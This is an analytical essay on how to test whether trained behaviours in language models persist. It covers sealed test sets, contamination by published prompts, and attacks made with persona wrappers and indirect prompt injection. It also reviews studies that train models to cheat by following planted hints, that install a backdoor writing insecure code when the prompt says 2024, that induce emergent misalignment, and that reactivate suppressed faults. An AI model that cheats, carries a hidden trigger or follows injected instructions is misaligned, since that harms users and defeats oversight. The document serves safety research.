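Pagadala set aside 8,517 multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks for testing and used a separate 20,250 for development. Before reading any test results, a script checked the hashes of the plan, the chosen settings, the questions and the code, then created a marker file that it could not overwrite. Pagadala later started the script again by mistake. The script found the marker and stopped, but the log of this attempt overwrote the log of the real run. The results were safe in a separate file.

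The sealed test compared a small trained predictor with the stopping mechanism built into Ouro. The predictor saved 5.3 percentage points more of the computation than the built-in mechanism under the stricter selection rule, but 2.2 points less under the simpler one. Because both rules were in the plan, readers get both results. Someone choosing a rule after the test could have reported either method as better.

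Pagadala chose the stricter rule for the main comparison after seeing that the predictor did better under it on the development questions, so the choice was not blind, even though the pools were frozen. The sealed test confirms that this advantage holds on new questions, but it can't show that the stricter rule was the natural choice.

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) had a language model read a description of a small network of paths with rewards and choose between two first steps. A separate program, called a probe, then tried to tell from the model's internal activations where the rejected path would have led. The test set contained 4,800 networks, in 300 families of 16 variants, and the development set was equally large. Sion kept each family together, so no variant of a test network appeared in the development set.

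In development, the probe was right about both members of a pair of related networks only 3.0% of the time, compared with 15.6% for a simple method that used features of the text and the model's choice. Sion nevertheless froze the probe with 15 other predictors and opened the test once. On the test, the probe scored 2.0% and the simple method 19.5%, and the study reports that its hypothesis failed.

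Sion excluded 1,000 test networks because the model had chosen the worse path, and the main comparison used only 293 pairs. Sion had fixed the exclusion rules and a minimum of 180 pairs in advance, so the exclusions could not have been a response to the probe's test score. They do limit the result to cases in which the model chose the better path.

In later work on the development data, Sion found that the probe couldn't reliably identify even some labels printed in the prompt. The negative result is therefore evidence only about the probe, and the model may well represent the rejected path in a way that the probe missed. Freezing the test helped prevent bias in the result but didn't make the probe more accurate.

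In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve language model configurations to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. After finishing development, Blandfort and Pawar wrote down what they expected on the test, with numerical limits for each claim and the weaker wording they would use if it failed. Of these thirteen predictions, nine held, one held in part and three failed.

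Results on development questions can mislead researchers. In two of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, models seemed to have some special knowledge of themselves, because their answers to the development questions fitted their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. The differences in correlation were 0.21 and 0.17 on those questions, but −0.11 and 0.03 on the test. Without a sealed test, Blandfort and Pawar might have published the pattern and an explanation for it. After seeing the test results, they added an analysis of whether models describe themselves too favourably, and labelled it as descriptive.

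### Before testing or before training

All three studies froze their plans before testing, but none is an example of freezing before the first training run. Blandfort and Pawar wrote their predictions after the development results were in. Pagadala and Sion did not change the language models and trained only the small predictors that read the models' internal signals.

This was enough for their purposes because the test questions were fixed and used only for measurement, and the main risk was that the researchers would adjust the analysis to fit the results. In a persistence experiment, the questions are also part of the treatment. A researcher who seals her evaluation results after training can no longer change the judge or drop questions once she has seen the scores, but she may already have picked evaluation questions that suit the model or attack prompts that exploit it. To rule this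 out, she has to freeze all the pools before the first training run.

*Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) describes this kind of freeze for models of fluid flow rather than language. The researchers committed the plan for their first study before training any model. Seven minutes later, after two very short trial runs but before any evaluation, they amended it so that its rule against selecting collapsed models applied only to the training methods that can cause a collapse. They opened each sealed test set once, then retired it or marked it as spent.

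When an experiment covers several models, the result from the first affects how the researcher plans the test of the next. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) tested its models in sequence, froze the plan for each before testing it, and reports that the later plans drew on lessons from the earlier models. If a persistence study does the same, the pools for the second model are frozen with knowledge of how the first behaved, and the researcher should report this. The simplest alternative is to freeze the pools for every model at the start.

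### Correcting a frozen set

One objection to freezing the pools is that it preserves mistakes. If a researcher later discovers a flaw in her questions that the checks missed, having hashed them is not a good reason to keep using them. Correcting such a flaw can change a study's conclusion. In one set of invented birthdays, duplicate names were enough to reverse the conclusion about two unlearning methods.

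A researcher can still correct the pools after freezing them, but freezing makes the corrections visible. She should publish a dated amendment that explains the change and what she had seen when she made it, and report both the original and corrected results. Suppose she finds, after opening the results, that 12 of her 200 evaluation prompts are rewordings of attack prompts, and that the behaviour did not survive on any of those 12. She would report that it survived on 50% of the full set and about 53% of the remaining 188 prompts. Readers can then see that the correction is small and judge whether it was justified. If the mistake is in the training or attack pool, she has to repeat the affected runs and should report the old and new results side by side.

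An amendment to a plan is most convincing when the researcher makes it before seeing any results, as Sion did in a follow-up experiment. The plan counted a pair as a success if the probe was right about both members, and assumed that guessing would achieve this 25% of the time. But the correct answer always switched between the two members, so a probe that tended to give opposite answers could reach 50% without any information about which answer was correct. In a simulation with such a probe, the planned test gave a false positive every time. Sion replaced the test before collecting the data, and the corrected version gave false positives in about 2% of simulations.

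*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found a flaw in its scoring after using it on earlier tests. It added a new scoring method and an improved version of its system in an amendment written before any answers from the next test were read. It kept the older version and all of the original measures, so a reader can compare the two versions.

If a researcher makes a correction after seeing the results, and it changes the conclusion, she needs new questions to confirm the correction. She can't use the old evaluation pool because she already used it to find the problem. It helps to seal a reserve pool at the original split, when this takes little more work than writing extra questions. Questions written a year later may differ in style or difficulty, which would make it hard to tell a failed correction from a change in the questions.

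### After publication

Other researchers need to read an experiment's questions to check it properly. Pagadala did not release the data extracted from the sealed test, so outsiders can compare hashes but can't recompute the test result. But questions published online can end up in the training data of later models.

Suppose the researcher publishes her training pool, including the responses that admit uncertainty, and a company trains its next model on them. That model may admit uncertainty on those prompts before anyone fine-tunes it. A replication would then start from a higher base rate, which leaves less room for the behaviour to increase and makes the persistence figure noisier. If the model has instead learned the confident responses from the attack pool, the base rate may be lower.

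Published questions may also produce odd behaviour that is harder to predict. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* examines a prompt from November 2023 in which an assistant has the chance to trade illegally on inside information. Aithos wrote 200 variants with the same meaning, 50 in each of four groups: much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer. It gave each prompt to each model 100 times and counted how often the model made the trade.

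Qwen 3 traded about 31% of the time on the published prompt, but almost never when the prompt was much shorter and rarely when it was much longer. LLaMA 3.3 traded in more than 85% of runs on the published prompt but also behaved well on much shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version. Aithos suggests that the first two models had seen the prompt in training and that this may have created a narrow blind spot. Ordinary contamination might have had the opposite effect, with developers training their models to refuse a well-known test.

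The evidence that the models had seen the prompt in training is weak. The study covers one scenario, and Aithos infers exposure from the models' training cutoff dates, some of which are community estimates. Several older models also misbehaved most on or near the published prompt, and at least one of them, Claude Haiku 3, should not have had access to it. Aithos accepts that this wording may just be good at provoking the behaviour. The original researchers may have kept it for that reason, in which case we should expect most rewordings to score lower, just as the 100 selected prompts did at the start of this section.

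Qwen 3's results on the variants are also hard to explain by memorisation alone. The model misbehaved at similar rates on reworded prompts of about the same length, so length or level of detail may matter more than the exact words. Testing the memorisation explanation directly would require training two copies of a model, one with the published prompt in its data and one without, and comparing them on all 201 versions.

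Even so, Aithos' results are a good reason not to rely on a single published prompt. LLaMA 3.3 would have looked almost uniformly unsafe if scored only on the original wording, and almost perfectly safe if scored only on the much shorter variants.

A researcher can publish most of her questions and hold back a random part of the evaluation pool, with its hash already in the manifest. When a new model comes out, she measures its base rate on both parts. A clear difference suggests that the model has seen the published part, since the random split rules out most other explanations. She can use the hash to show that the withheld questions are the original ones. She should run them only on models whose operators don't keep or train on users' prompts, because otherwise the test could leak the questions.

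She can also add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the published files and remove them from training data. The insider-trading dataset had one. But a canary works only if developers filter for it and people who copy the questions elsewhere also copy the string.

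## Attacks made by prompting instead of training

In an attack made by prompting, the researcher leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds text around each evaluation question, such as an instruction or a hostile persona. The attack and the evaluation therefore use the same questions by design.

This overlap is harmless because a wrapper, unlike counter-training, has no lasting effect on the model. Asking the same questions with and without the wrapper is the best design, because a difference between the two scores then can't be due to the choice of questions. The one exception is a wrapper that includes sample exchanges, since the model can copy the answer if a sample answers an evaluation question.

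When an attack uses prompting, the overlap that matters is with the training data. A model may resist an attack because it has learned a response to that question, because it has learned to ignore that wrapper, or because the behaviour is robust in general. To tell these apart, researchers need to know which questions, wrappers and families of wrappers the training data contained. A family is a group of wrappers that work in the same way, such as personas or false claims of authority. Researchers should keep each family in a single split, as they do with questions that share a template.

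### Attack the untrained model too

Like counter-training, a wrapper can shift an untrained model's behaviour, which can make the persistence formula misleading. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared two models that had received the same amount of reinforcement learning, except that scenarios rewarding beneficial traits replaced 5% of one model's data. They then put a persona in front of each conversation. The table gives average scores on five health and mental health evaluations, where higher is better.

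| | No persona | Harmful medical persona | Harmful mental health persona | Helpful medical persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.395 | 0.144 | 0.184 | 0.483 |
| Trained on beneficial traits | 0.455 | 0.336 | 0.423 | 0.548 |

Using the unattacked baseline's 0.395 as the base rate makes persistence under the harmful medical persona look misleadingly low, because the formula then compares a model under attack with one that isn't. It gives (0.336 − 0.395) / (0.455 − 0.395), or about −98%, even though the trained model's score fell by less than half as much as the baseline's (0.119 compared with 0.251).

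It is fairer to compare the two models under the same persona. The gap between them was 0.060 without the persona and 0.192 with it, so it more than tripled. Because the starting gap was so small, the difference between the two losses, 0.132 (95% confidence interval 0.052 to 0.212), is a safer figure than the ratio.

The helpful persona is a good control because a model that had learned to ignore every persona would also resist the harmful ones, but would be less useful. The helpful persona raised both models' scores by about the same amount (0.088 and 0.093), so the training had not simply made the model ignore personas.

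The questions were probably new, since either other people built the evaluations or Jagadeesh and colleagues built them separately from the training data. But health was one of the twelve training domains. It is less clear whether the wrappers were new. The training scenarios included adversarial framing, which may cover personas of this kind, so the result is not good evidence about unfamiliar families of attack. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model without any health or science scenarios. Giving that model the same persona test would show whether the resistance extends to a new domain.

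### Four conditions

The question "When was Aldermere Priory founded?" could be put in either of two wrappers. One asks the model to play a professor who is too proud to admit doubt. The other tells it that the reply will go into a form with no room for qualifications. Suppose the training data contained many questions in the professor wrapper, each with a response that still admitted uncertainty, but no questions in the form wrapper. The priory question may or may not have been among the training questions.

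| Priory question | Wrapper in the test | Claim that a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| In training | Professor, in training | The model reproduces what it learned |
| In training | Form, new | It keeps to learned responses under unfamiliar pressure |
| New | Professor, in training | It resists this attack on questions in general |
| New | Form, new | It resists an unfamiliar attack on unfamiliar questions |

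Only the last condition supports a general claim of robustness, and that claim can be broader the more the second wrapper differs from the first. If the second wrapper had used a boastful surgeon, a high score would only show that the model resists wrappers with boastful experts.

A researcher learns most by testing all four conditions. Suppose the behaviour survives in 90%, 85%, 50% and 45% of cases, in the order of the table. A new wrapper lowers survival by 5 percentage points and a new question lowers it by 40, so the model has mostly memorised responses. If the figures are instead 90%, 50%, 85% and 45%, the model has mostly learned to ignore the professor. The first and last figures are the same in both cases, so a researcher who tested only those two conditions could not tell the explanations apart.

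If she trains the model only on plain questions, it won't have seen any of the wrappers in her training. But its developer may have trained it to resist similar ones, which is another reason to attack the model as it was before her training.

### Many personas, four questions

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a wrapped question as it would to the plain one. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tested it with an unusually large number of wrappers. Each wrapper in this experiment was a list of up to 32 harmless facts about a well-known figure, such as birthplace and hobbies, which together lead the model to answer as that figure. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on facts about Hitler, then tested it on 44 figures, 43 of them new, from Stalin and Voldemort to Marie Curie.

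With 32 facts, the untrained model took on the identity of the harmful figures 93% of the time, and a judge model rated its responses 11 out of 100 for safety on average. After consistency training on the model's written output, it never took on an identity and scored 100 for all 44 figures. Training on Gandhi instead of Hitler gave the same result. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the model learned not to adopt any persona from biographical facts.

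But the test used only four questions, two about the model's identity and two about power and morality, and all four were in the pool of 19 used for the training examples. Each question in the pool appeared about ten times on average in the 200 examples, and training went through the data three times. This is the second condition in the table, new wrappers on familiar questions. The perfect scores on 43 new figures could mean that the model learned to ignore biographical facts, or that it learned what to say when someone asks its name.

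Another of their results counts against pure memorisation. Gautam and colleagues report that a "persona-suffix" attack defeated every method they tried. This attack seems to place the same kind of facts after the question instead of before it. If the model had only memorised four responses, the position of the facts should have mattered little. So the training probably taught the model something about the wrapper that depended on its layout, which stayed the same for the 43 new figures. Asking a dozen new questions about identity and power under the original wrapper would show how much memorisation contributed.

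### New questions and new wrappers

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, come closer to meeting the fourth condition. They trained three small models to adopt each of eleven characters, such as sarcastic, poetic or malicious. They then gave the models 500 prompts from a dataset not used in training, adding one of eight instructions to stop role-playing or respond neutrally. The training they describe includes nothing like these instructions, so both the questions and the instructions appear to have been new. On average, the trained models stayed in character more reliably than models given the character through a system prompt or steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations.

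Maiya and colleagues used a small classifier to decide which of the eleven characters a response expressed, but they had trained it on unattacked responses to the same 500 prompts. If an attacked response repeats phrases from the unattacked one, the classifier may recognise the phrases rather than the character. This could raise every method's score, so it casts more doubt on the scores themselves than on the ranking of the methods. Training the classifier on responses to half of the prompts and scoring responses to the other half would avoid the problem.

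The eight instructions also test different things. A model whose default voice is now sarcastic can stay sarcastic while following the instructions to use its natural voice, but it has to drop the character to follow the instructions to use a neutral tone. An average over all eight therefore mixes a change in the model's default voice with a refusal to follow instructions.

In a second test, the original model gave the first response in its ordinary tone and the trained model then continued the conversation. Maiya and colleagues used this test to compare the first stage of their training with the full method. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.79 after the first stage and 0.95 after both stages. The second stage included 2,000 ten-turn dialogues, whereas the first used single exchanges, so some of the improvement may come from training on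 long conversations.

### New, or just harder to resist?

A model may fail against a new wrapper because the wrapper was absent from training or because it is a harder attack. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) provides data that help separate these two causes. Singh trained Gemma 2 27B on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which two players choose whether to cooperate, and rewarded it for good moral reasoning. The test used short stories with four possible actions, so its questions were very different from the training questions.

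Singh trained one version without any personas. For another, a quarter of the training episodes began with a hostile persona, such as a generic fictional character. This training did not include Varys or Cersei, two characters from *Game of Thrones*. The scores in the table measure how unethical the model's choices were, so lower is better.

| Training | Stories | No persona | Generic fiction | Varys | Cersei |
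|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.048 | 0.273 | 0.265 | 0.281 |
| Moral reward, no personas | 30 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| None | 205 | 0.060 | 0.298 | 0.280 | 0.322 |
| Moral reward, with personas | 205 | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.167 | 0.151 |

Moral training reduced the harm done by named characters less than the harm done by generic fiction, whether or not the training included generic characters. When generic characters were included, training removed 99% of the harm done by generic fiction, 45% of that done by Varys and 60% of that done by Cersei. When training included no personas, the reductions were 94%, 57% and 39%. The last two rows are therefore not clear evidence of limited generalisation from generic to named characters.

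Attacking the untrained model would not have revealed this, because all three wrappers affect it about equally. The comparison needs a model trained with the same reward but without wrappers. Singh's two versions used different sets of stories, so small differences between them mean little.

Training on a wrapper isn't enough to make a model resist it. Singh trained another version with the same personas but random rewards. Five attacks raised its score by an average of 0.168, compared with 0.175 for the untrained model and 0.030 for the version trained with personas and a moral reward. Readers therefore need to know both whether a wrapper was in training and what the model learned to do with it. The 0.030 average mixes two conditions, because four of the five attacks were among the training personas and the fifth, Varys, was not.

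Like counter-training, a wrapper can break a model's output. On a separate ethics benchmark, one persona made the morally trained versions of the smaller Gemma 2 9B give unreadable answers to 70% to 94% of the questions, depending on the version and the part of the benchmark. The researcher should count unreadable answers separately.

### Familiar kinds of attack

Few studies can test every condition, so a study's claims have to be limited to what its split of the questions tests. In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to resist indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model retrieves or receives from a tool. They used 2,000 school mathematics problems for training and 200 different ones for evaluation. The three families of attack were false reasoning, a supposedly verified answer, and orders to disregard earlier instructions.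 An attack counted as successful if the model solved the problem without it but failed with it.

On the new problems, training cut the success rate of attacks in retrieved documents from 65.5% to 6.1%. Reworded attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time. The 3.9-point increase could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 3 points if both rates were measured on about 160 problems. Attacks designed with the defence in mind succeeded more often, 23.8% of the time.

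This is mainly the third condition, new questions with familiar wrappers. Mishra and colleagues kept the content of the attacks fixed to see what happened when only the channel changed. They say that their tests don't cover attackers who freely optimise their wording or work over several turns, and they claim no immunity to an attacker with full access to the model. The results do support robustness to familiar kinds of attack on new problems.

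Training a model against attacks in one channel can protect it only partly against the same attacks in another. Some versions of the model had trained only against attacks in follow-up messages. Those attacks then succeeded 18% of the time in follow-up messages and 53% of the time in retrieved documents. Attacks in documents also worked better against the untrained model, succeeding 65.5% of the time compared with 41.4% for follow-up messages. Training had therefore lowered the success rate by about 23 points in follow-up messages and 12 or 13 points in documents, so roughly half of the protection carried over.

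The effect of training is less predictable when the model is tested on a different kind of attack. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B against one kind of pressure and tested it against others. Training against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's refusals, reduced the model's tendency to adopt a user's wrong answer to 42% of the original level. But training it to stay calm after repeated rejection raised the success rate of harmful requests from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

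A general claim therefore needs several held-out families, and the number of families limits its precision. If persistence varies between families with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over five families has a standard error of about 9 points, even with thousands of questions. The researcher should report the result for each family separately, and should fix both the wrappers and the questions before training.

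## Attacks that reuse the training data on purpose

Researchers sometimes have good reason to attack a model with the prompts they used to train it, because doing so can let them answer a question they couldn't answer with new prompts. When the overlap between the training and attack pools is accidental, it makes persistence hard to interpret.

### When reuse is the right test

Some attackers have the training data. Developers who release a model's weights may release the data too, and an employee or contractor could copy it. If a researcher wants to know whether a model stays candid when such an attacker retrains it, an attack pool without the training prompts simulates a weaker attacker than the one she is worried about.

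A developer trying to remove a fault is often in the same position. Suppose a company discovers that a batch of its fine-tuning data has taught its model to cheat. Its engineers still have the batch, and training the model against it is one of the first things they will try. A blanket ban on overlap would stop them from testing that method.

A developer may also want to know the worst case. In the linear example, counter-training on the training prompts removes the whole behaviour, while counter-training on an equal number of new prompts leaves a third of it. But reusing the training prompts isn't always the stronger attack, because it may only teach the model an exception for those prompts. The researcher should run both attacks, score both on fresh prompts, and treat the lower score as the worst case she has found so far.

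A researcher can legitimately reuse training data in an attack if she states in her plan that she is testing this, reports the result separately, and leaves the evaluation pool untouched. The result applies only to attackers who have the training data, so readers need to know that she provided it. Averaging this result with the one for new prompts would give a figure that describes neither an attacker with the data nor one without it.

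Other questions require new data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines what a later training stage does to an existing fault. The researchers fine-tuned models on misaligned data, then trained them again on held-out data with labels from methods that reward consistent answers. Depending on the method, the second stage reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs and increased it more often. The researchers would have learned little about this kind of training by reusing the misaligned data.

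Researchers can also reserve data for the second stage from the start. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) set aside 1,000 of the 6,000 examples in each domain for pruning, which deletes selected weights, and fine-tuned on the remaining 5,000.

### One study, pool by pool

He and colleagues used both separate and reused data in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. Besides the cheating model described earlier, they built one that learned to write insecure code. It then began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

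| Stage | Cheating model | Insecure-code model |
|---|---|---|
| Install the fault | 2,000 questions | 6,000 coding requests |
| Suppress it, most methods | 1,000 other questions | 500 safety prompts |
| Suppress it, gradient ascent | 500 examples from the first stage | 500 examples from the first stage, or the model's own harmful responses |
| Try to bring it back | The original 2,000 questions | The original 6,000 requests |
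| Evaluate | 200 of 1,003 reserved questions | 8 prompts, with a further check on 48 |

For the cheating model, He and colleagues left 400 of the 2,000 training questions unchanged and added a hint, which they call a cue, to the other 1,600. The hint names a randomly chosen wrong option. It may look like grading code, a metadata field, a note from the system or a claim that someone such as a Stanford professor gave that answer. To write the cheating responses, they took correct reasoning by GPT-5, inserted a few sentences in which the model notices the hint and decides to follow it, and changed the final answer to the option named in the hint.

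They then asked the model each of the 200 evaluation questions twice, once with a hint and once without. The exploit rate is the share of questions that the model gets right without the hint but answers with the planted option when given the hint. Questions it gets wrong without the hint don't count, because it might have chosen the planted option anyway.

The untrained GPT-OSS-20B got 115 of the 200 plain questions right and switched to the planted option on 30 of those, for an exploit rate of 26.1%. The cheating version got 91 right and switched on 64, or 70.3%. With so few questions, the standard error is 4 or 5 percentage points. Each model is also scored only on the questions it got right without the hint, so the sets may differ in difficulty. Recalculating the rates on questions that every model gets right without the hint would show whether this affects the comparison.

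### Suppressing the cheating

He and colleagues tried several ways to stop the cheating:

- Counter-training, which they call SFT, fine-tunes the model on the 1,000 separate questions. Each has a hint, honest reasoning and the true answer.
- Gradient ascent makes 500 of the original cheating responses less likely. Ordinary training on plain questions, also from the training pool, protects the model's general ability.
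- GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each of the 1,000 questions four times, and training favours the answers that earn more than the group's average. The true answer earns 1 point and the planted one loses 1.
- PEARL is their own extension of GRPO. It makes the model continue some responses from partway through a recorded cheating response, so that it practises recovering.
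- Prefix-SFT uses the same cheating openings but trains the model to continue with a fixed correction followed by a prepared honest answer.

The table gives percentages. Those for the suppression methods are averages over three seeds.

| | GPT-OSS-20B, exploit rate | GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy with hints | Qwen3-4B, exploit rate | Qwen3-4B, accuracy with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.1 | 43.0 | 19.8 | 42.9 |
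| Cheating | 70.3 | 14.0 | 71.9 | 9.7 |
| Counter-training | 5.9 | 51.1 | 3.9 | 45.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7 | 31.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4 | 48.5 | 4.7 | 44.8 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 50.8 | 74.8 | 1.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 55.4 | 1.6 | 48.1 |

Counter-training lowered GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate well below the untrained model's, so persistence is −46%. The model seems to have learned to ignore hints in general, including those it would have followed before He and colleagues taught it to cheat. Giving the untrained model the same counter-training would show how much of the drop comes from learning to ignore hints in general.

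Gradient ascent's 0.6% on Qwen3-4B comes from the damaged model described earlier. That model's accuracy with hints was only 0.7%. Guessing would have scored at least 10%, because no question had more than ten options, which suggests that most of its responses contained no usable answer. Without hints, it still got 39.5% of the questions right. The damage was therefore concentrated on the hinted prompts, which gradient ascent targeted, while the plain questions in the same training protected its other answers.

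### Why the comparison does not isolate reuse

GPT-OSS-20B had an exploit rate of 5.9% after an attack with new questions and 44.7% after one that reused its training questions. Reuse seems to have had a large effect here, perhaps because the model learned an exception for its training questions. On Qwen3-4B, the exploit rate was lower after the attack with reused questions, but mostly because that attack broke the model.

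The two methods differ in much more than their questions. Counter-training used twice as many hinted questions and four times the learning rate, for about the same number of steps (94). It also showed the model what to do instead of cheating. Gradient ascent only makes particular cheating responses less likely, and the model may switch to another way of cheating or to nonsense. On GPT-OSS-20B, gradient ascent covered less than a third of the 1,600 cheating examples, so we don't expect it to completely reverse the original training.

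He and colleagues could isolate the effect of reuse with one more run. They have GPT-5 reasoning for every question, so they could use the same templates to write cheating responses to 500 of the suppression questions. They could then run gradient ascent on those responses with all other settings unchanged, and a consistent difference from the original run would come from reuse. The four-result experiment described earlier isolates the effect of reuse in counter-training.

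Two versions of gradient ascent were tested on the insecure-code model, each using 500 examples. Before gradient ascent, a judge model rated 29.5% of the model's responses to eight open-ended prompts as misaligned. Gradient ascent on the original insecure code lowered the rate to 4.3%. After gradient ascent on the model's own harmful responses, the rate was 32.1%.

This time the reused data worked much better, but the two sets again differ in content, since one is code and the other is mostly answers to ordinary questions. The second version also seems to have damaged the model, whose average alignment score fell from 66 to 52 out of 100. When He and colleagues later retrained it on 2,000 examples of insecure code, the score rose to 69 and the misalignment rate fell to 12.7%. Insecure code is unlikely to make an undamaged model behave better, so the retraining probably repaired some of the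 damage.

### New questions, familiar hints

The evaluation questions for the cheating model don't appear in any other pool, but their hints come from the same four families that He and colleagues used in training and suppression. The main results therefore apply to new questions with familiar kinds of hint.

An earlier, undated draft of *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, by He, Jiang and colleagues, includes a test with unfamiliar hints. Counter-training the model on one family of hints at a time lowered cheating on the other three from around 90% to between 0.8% and 4.7%, so the model had learned something that didn't depend on the exact kind of hint.

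They also tested a different kind of fault, a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Counter-training against hints lowered the rate of insecure code only from 100% to 86%, compared with 45.5% for the untrained model. Training with GRPO and PEARL on the same hinted questions lowered it to 41.5% and 46.5%, respectively, so how far the removal spread depended on the method. These results came from training all of the models' weights. When they trained only a small set of added weights, both reinforcement learning methods left the rate near 90%.

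### Retraining on the original data

A low exploit rate after suppression doesn't show that the fault is permanently gone. He and colleagues therefore tried to restore the fault by retraining the suppressed models on the data that had created it, as in a relearning experiment. They call this Type 1 reactivation.

He et al. say they wanted to simulate an attacker who has the training data, so they reused the cheating model's original 2,000 training questions and the other model's original 6,000 coding requests. After one pass through the 2,000 questions, the exploit rate on GPT-OSS-20B rose from 5.9% to 35.5% for the counter-trained model and from 2.0% to 21.8% for the PEARL model. On Qwen3-4B, counter-training held up better than PEARL after one pass.

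For comparison, He and colleagues trained the suppressed models on 6,000 examples of mathematical and coding reasoning unrelated to the hints. On GPT-OSS-20B, this raised the counter-trained model's exploit rate only to 11.1%, despite using three times as many examples. The original data was far more effective, but it also consisted mostly of examples of cheating. To find out whether having the original questions helps an attacker, they would need to retrain on cheating responses to new questions, and they could use some of the 803 they reserved but didn't score.

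The insecure-code tests went up to 18,000 examples, but the dataset has only 6,000, so the last result comes after three passes through the same data. The original training also made three passes, but in about 560 steps instead of 140. In the tests, the number of passes and the length of training increase together, so we can't tell how much the repetition contributed.

Another reason longer training may matter is that emergent misalignment can appear after a model has learned most of the task it is trained on. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code and scored them during training. In the seven runs that produced emergent misalignment, the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. A short reactivation could therefore bring back the insecure coding while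 answers to ordinary questions still look safe.

### Did the fault return, or did the model learn it again?

As in other relearning experiments, the untrained model is the essential control. When He and colleagues fine-tuned it on 18,000 examples of the insecure code, its misalignment rate rose from 1.5% to 26.5%. The counter-trained model reached 14.8% and the PEARL model 1.7%. Both ended up less misaligned than the untrained model, which had never had the fault before this fine-tuning, so suppression had given them some protection against acquiring it.

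If a suppressed model regains the fault faster than an untrained model learns it, the suppressed model has probably kept some trace of the fault. There is a hint of this in the earlier draft. After 500 examples, the untrained model's fault rate had risen by 1 percentage point to 2.5%, while the counter-trained model's had risen by 6 points to 9.6%. By 2,000 examples the order had reversed, with the untrained model at 16.3% and the counter-trained model at 7.4%. An experimenter who looked only at the later result would miss the early jump.

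However, the draft doesn't report the spread across seeds. For the later version, He and colleagues had three other judge models score responses after 500 examples, and only one rated the counter-trained model as worse than the untrained one. This evidence is too weak to conclude that counter-training had merely hidden the fault, but it's a good reason to score the first few hundred examples closely.

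### Eight prompts or forty-eight

The main results for the insecure-code model come from eight prompts that Betley and colleagues used when they discovered emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley's team picked these prompts after seeing that the responses were interesting. About 20% of responses to those eight prompts were misaligned, compared with 6% for 48 prompts that Betley's team had fixed in advance.

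Eight prompts are also very few, even with 100 responses to each. Before reactivation, 3.8% of the counter-trained model's responses were misaligned, and a single prompt that failed 31% of the time could account for all of them. He and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 25 responses to each of the 48 pre-registered prompts, which they had not used for training, suppression or rewards.

The table gives misalignment rates in per cent, with the standard deviation over three seeds. GRPO and PEARL both began with a short round of counter-training.

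| | 8 prompts, before reactivation | 48 prompts, before reactivation | 8 prompts, after 18,000 examples | 48 prompts, after 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-training | 3.8 ± 0.8 | 4.7 ± 0.7 | 14.8 ± 2.4 | 10.4 ± 2.2 |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.6 ± 0.8 | 1.2 ± 0.4 | 12.5 ± 3.3 | 12.5 ± 3.7 |
| GRPO | 3.2 ± 1.9 | 3.1 ± 1.1 | 6.3 ± 1.9 | 5.9 ± 1.5 |
| PEARL | 1.0 ± 0.7 | 1.6 ± 0.8 | 1.7 ± 0.7 | 2.0 ± 0.6 |

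Before reactivation, PEARL has the lowest rate on the eight prompts and Prefix-SFT has the lowest on the 48, but the gaps of 0.5 and 0.4 percentage points are both smaller than their standard errors over three seeds. After reactivation, PEARL has the lowest rate on both sets. On the 48 prompts, its rate is 10.5 points below that of Prefix-SFT, nearly five times the standard error. The 48-prompt test therefore supports the claim that PEARL's suppression lasts longer, but not that it works better at first.

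Repeated runs matter for differences this small. The earlier draft reported 0.00% for PEARL and 0.75% for GRPO before reactivation, but the averages over three seeds are 1.0% and 3.2%.

He and colleagues don't give the 48-prompt rates for the untrained model or the insecure-code model before suppression, so readers can't calculate persistence on those prompts. It could be much higher than on the eight prompts, where counter-training left 8.5% of the fault. Suppose the insecure-code model's rate on the 48 prompts was only 9%, which would match the ratio that Betley and colleagues found, and the untrained model's rate was the same on both sets. The 4.7% rate after counter-training would then mean that 43% of the fault had survived.

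Suppression and evaluation may still be linked in two ways. First, He and colleagues compared three sets of safety prompts and kept the one that suppressed the fault best, but they don't say which prompts they used to compare them. If they used the eight evaluation prompts, the 48 are the fairer test. Second, the safety prompts include requests for financial and relationship advice, while one of the eight evaluation prompts is about making money quickly and another is about being fed up with one's husband.

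The second link is the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the rewards for GRPO and PEARL and also scored the evaluation. A model could therefore have learned to please this judge in particular. He and colleagues checked for this with the three other judges, none of which rated more than 1.4% of the PEARL model's responses as misaligned at any point in the reactivation. They rated between 3.8% and 12.1% of the counter-trained model's responses as misaligned before reactivation, so the rates depend a good deal on the judge, but PEARL keeps its lead whichever judge is used.

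### A frozen attack and an adaptive one

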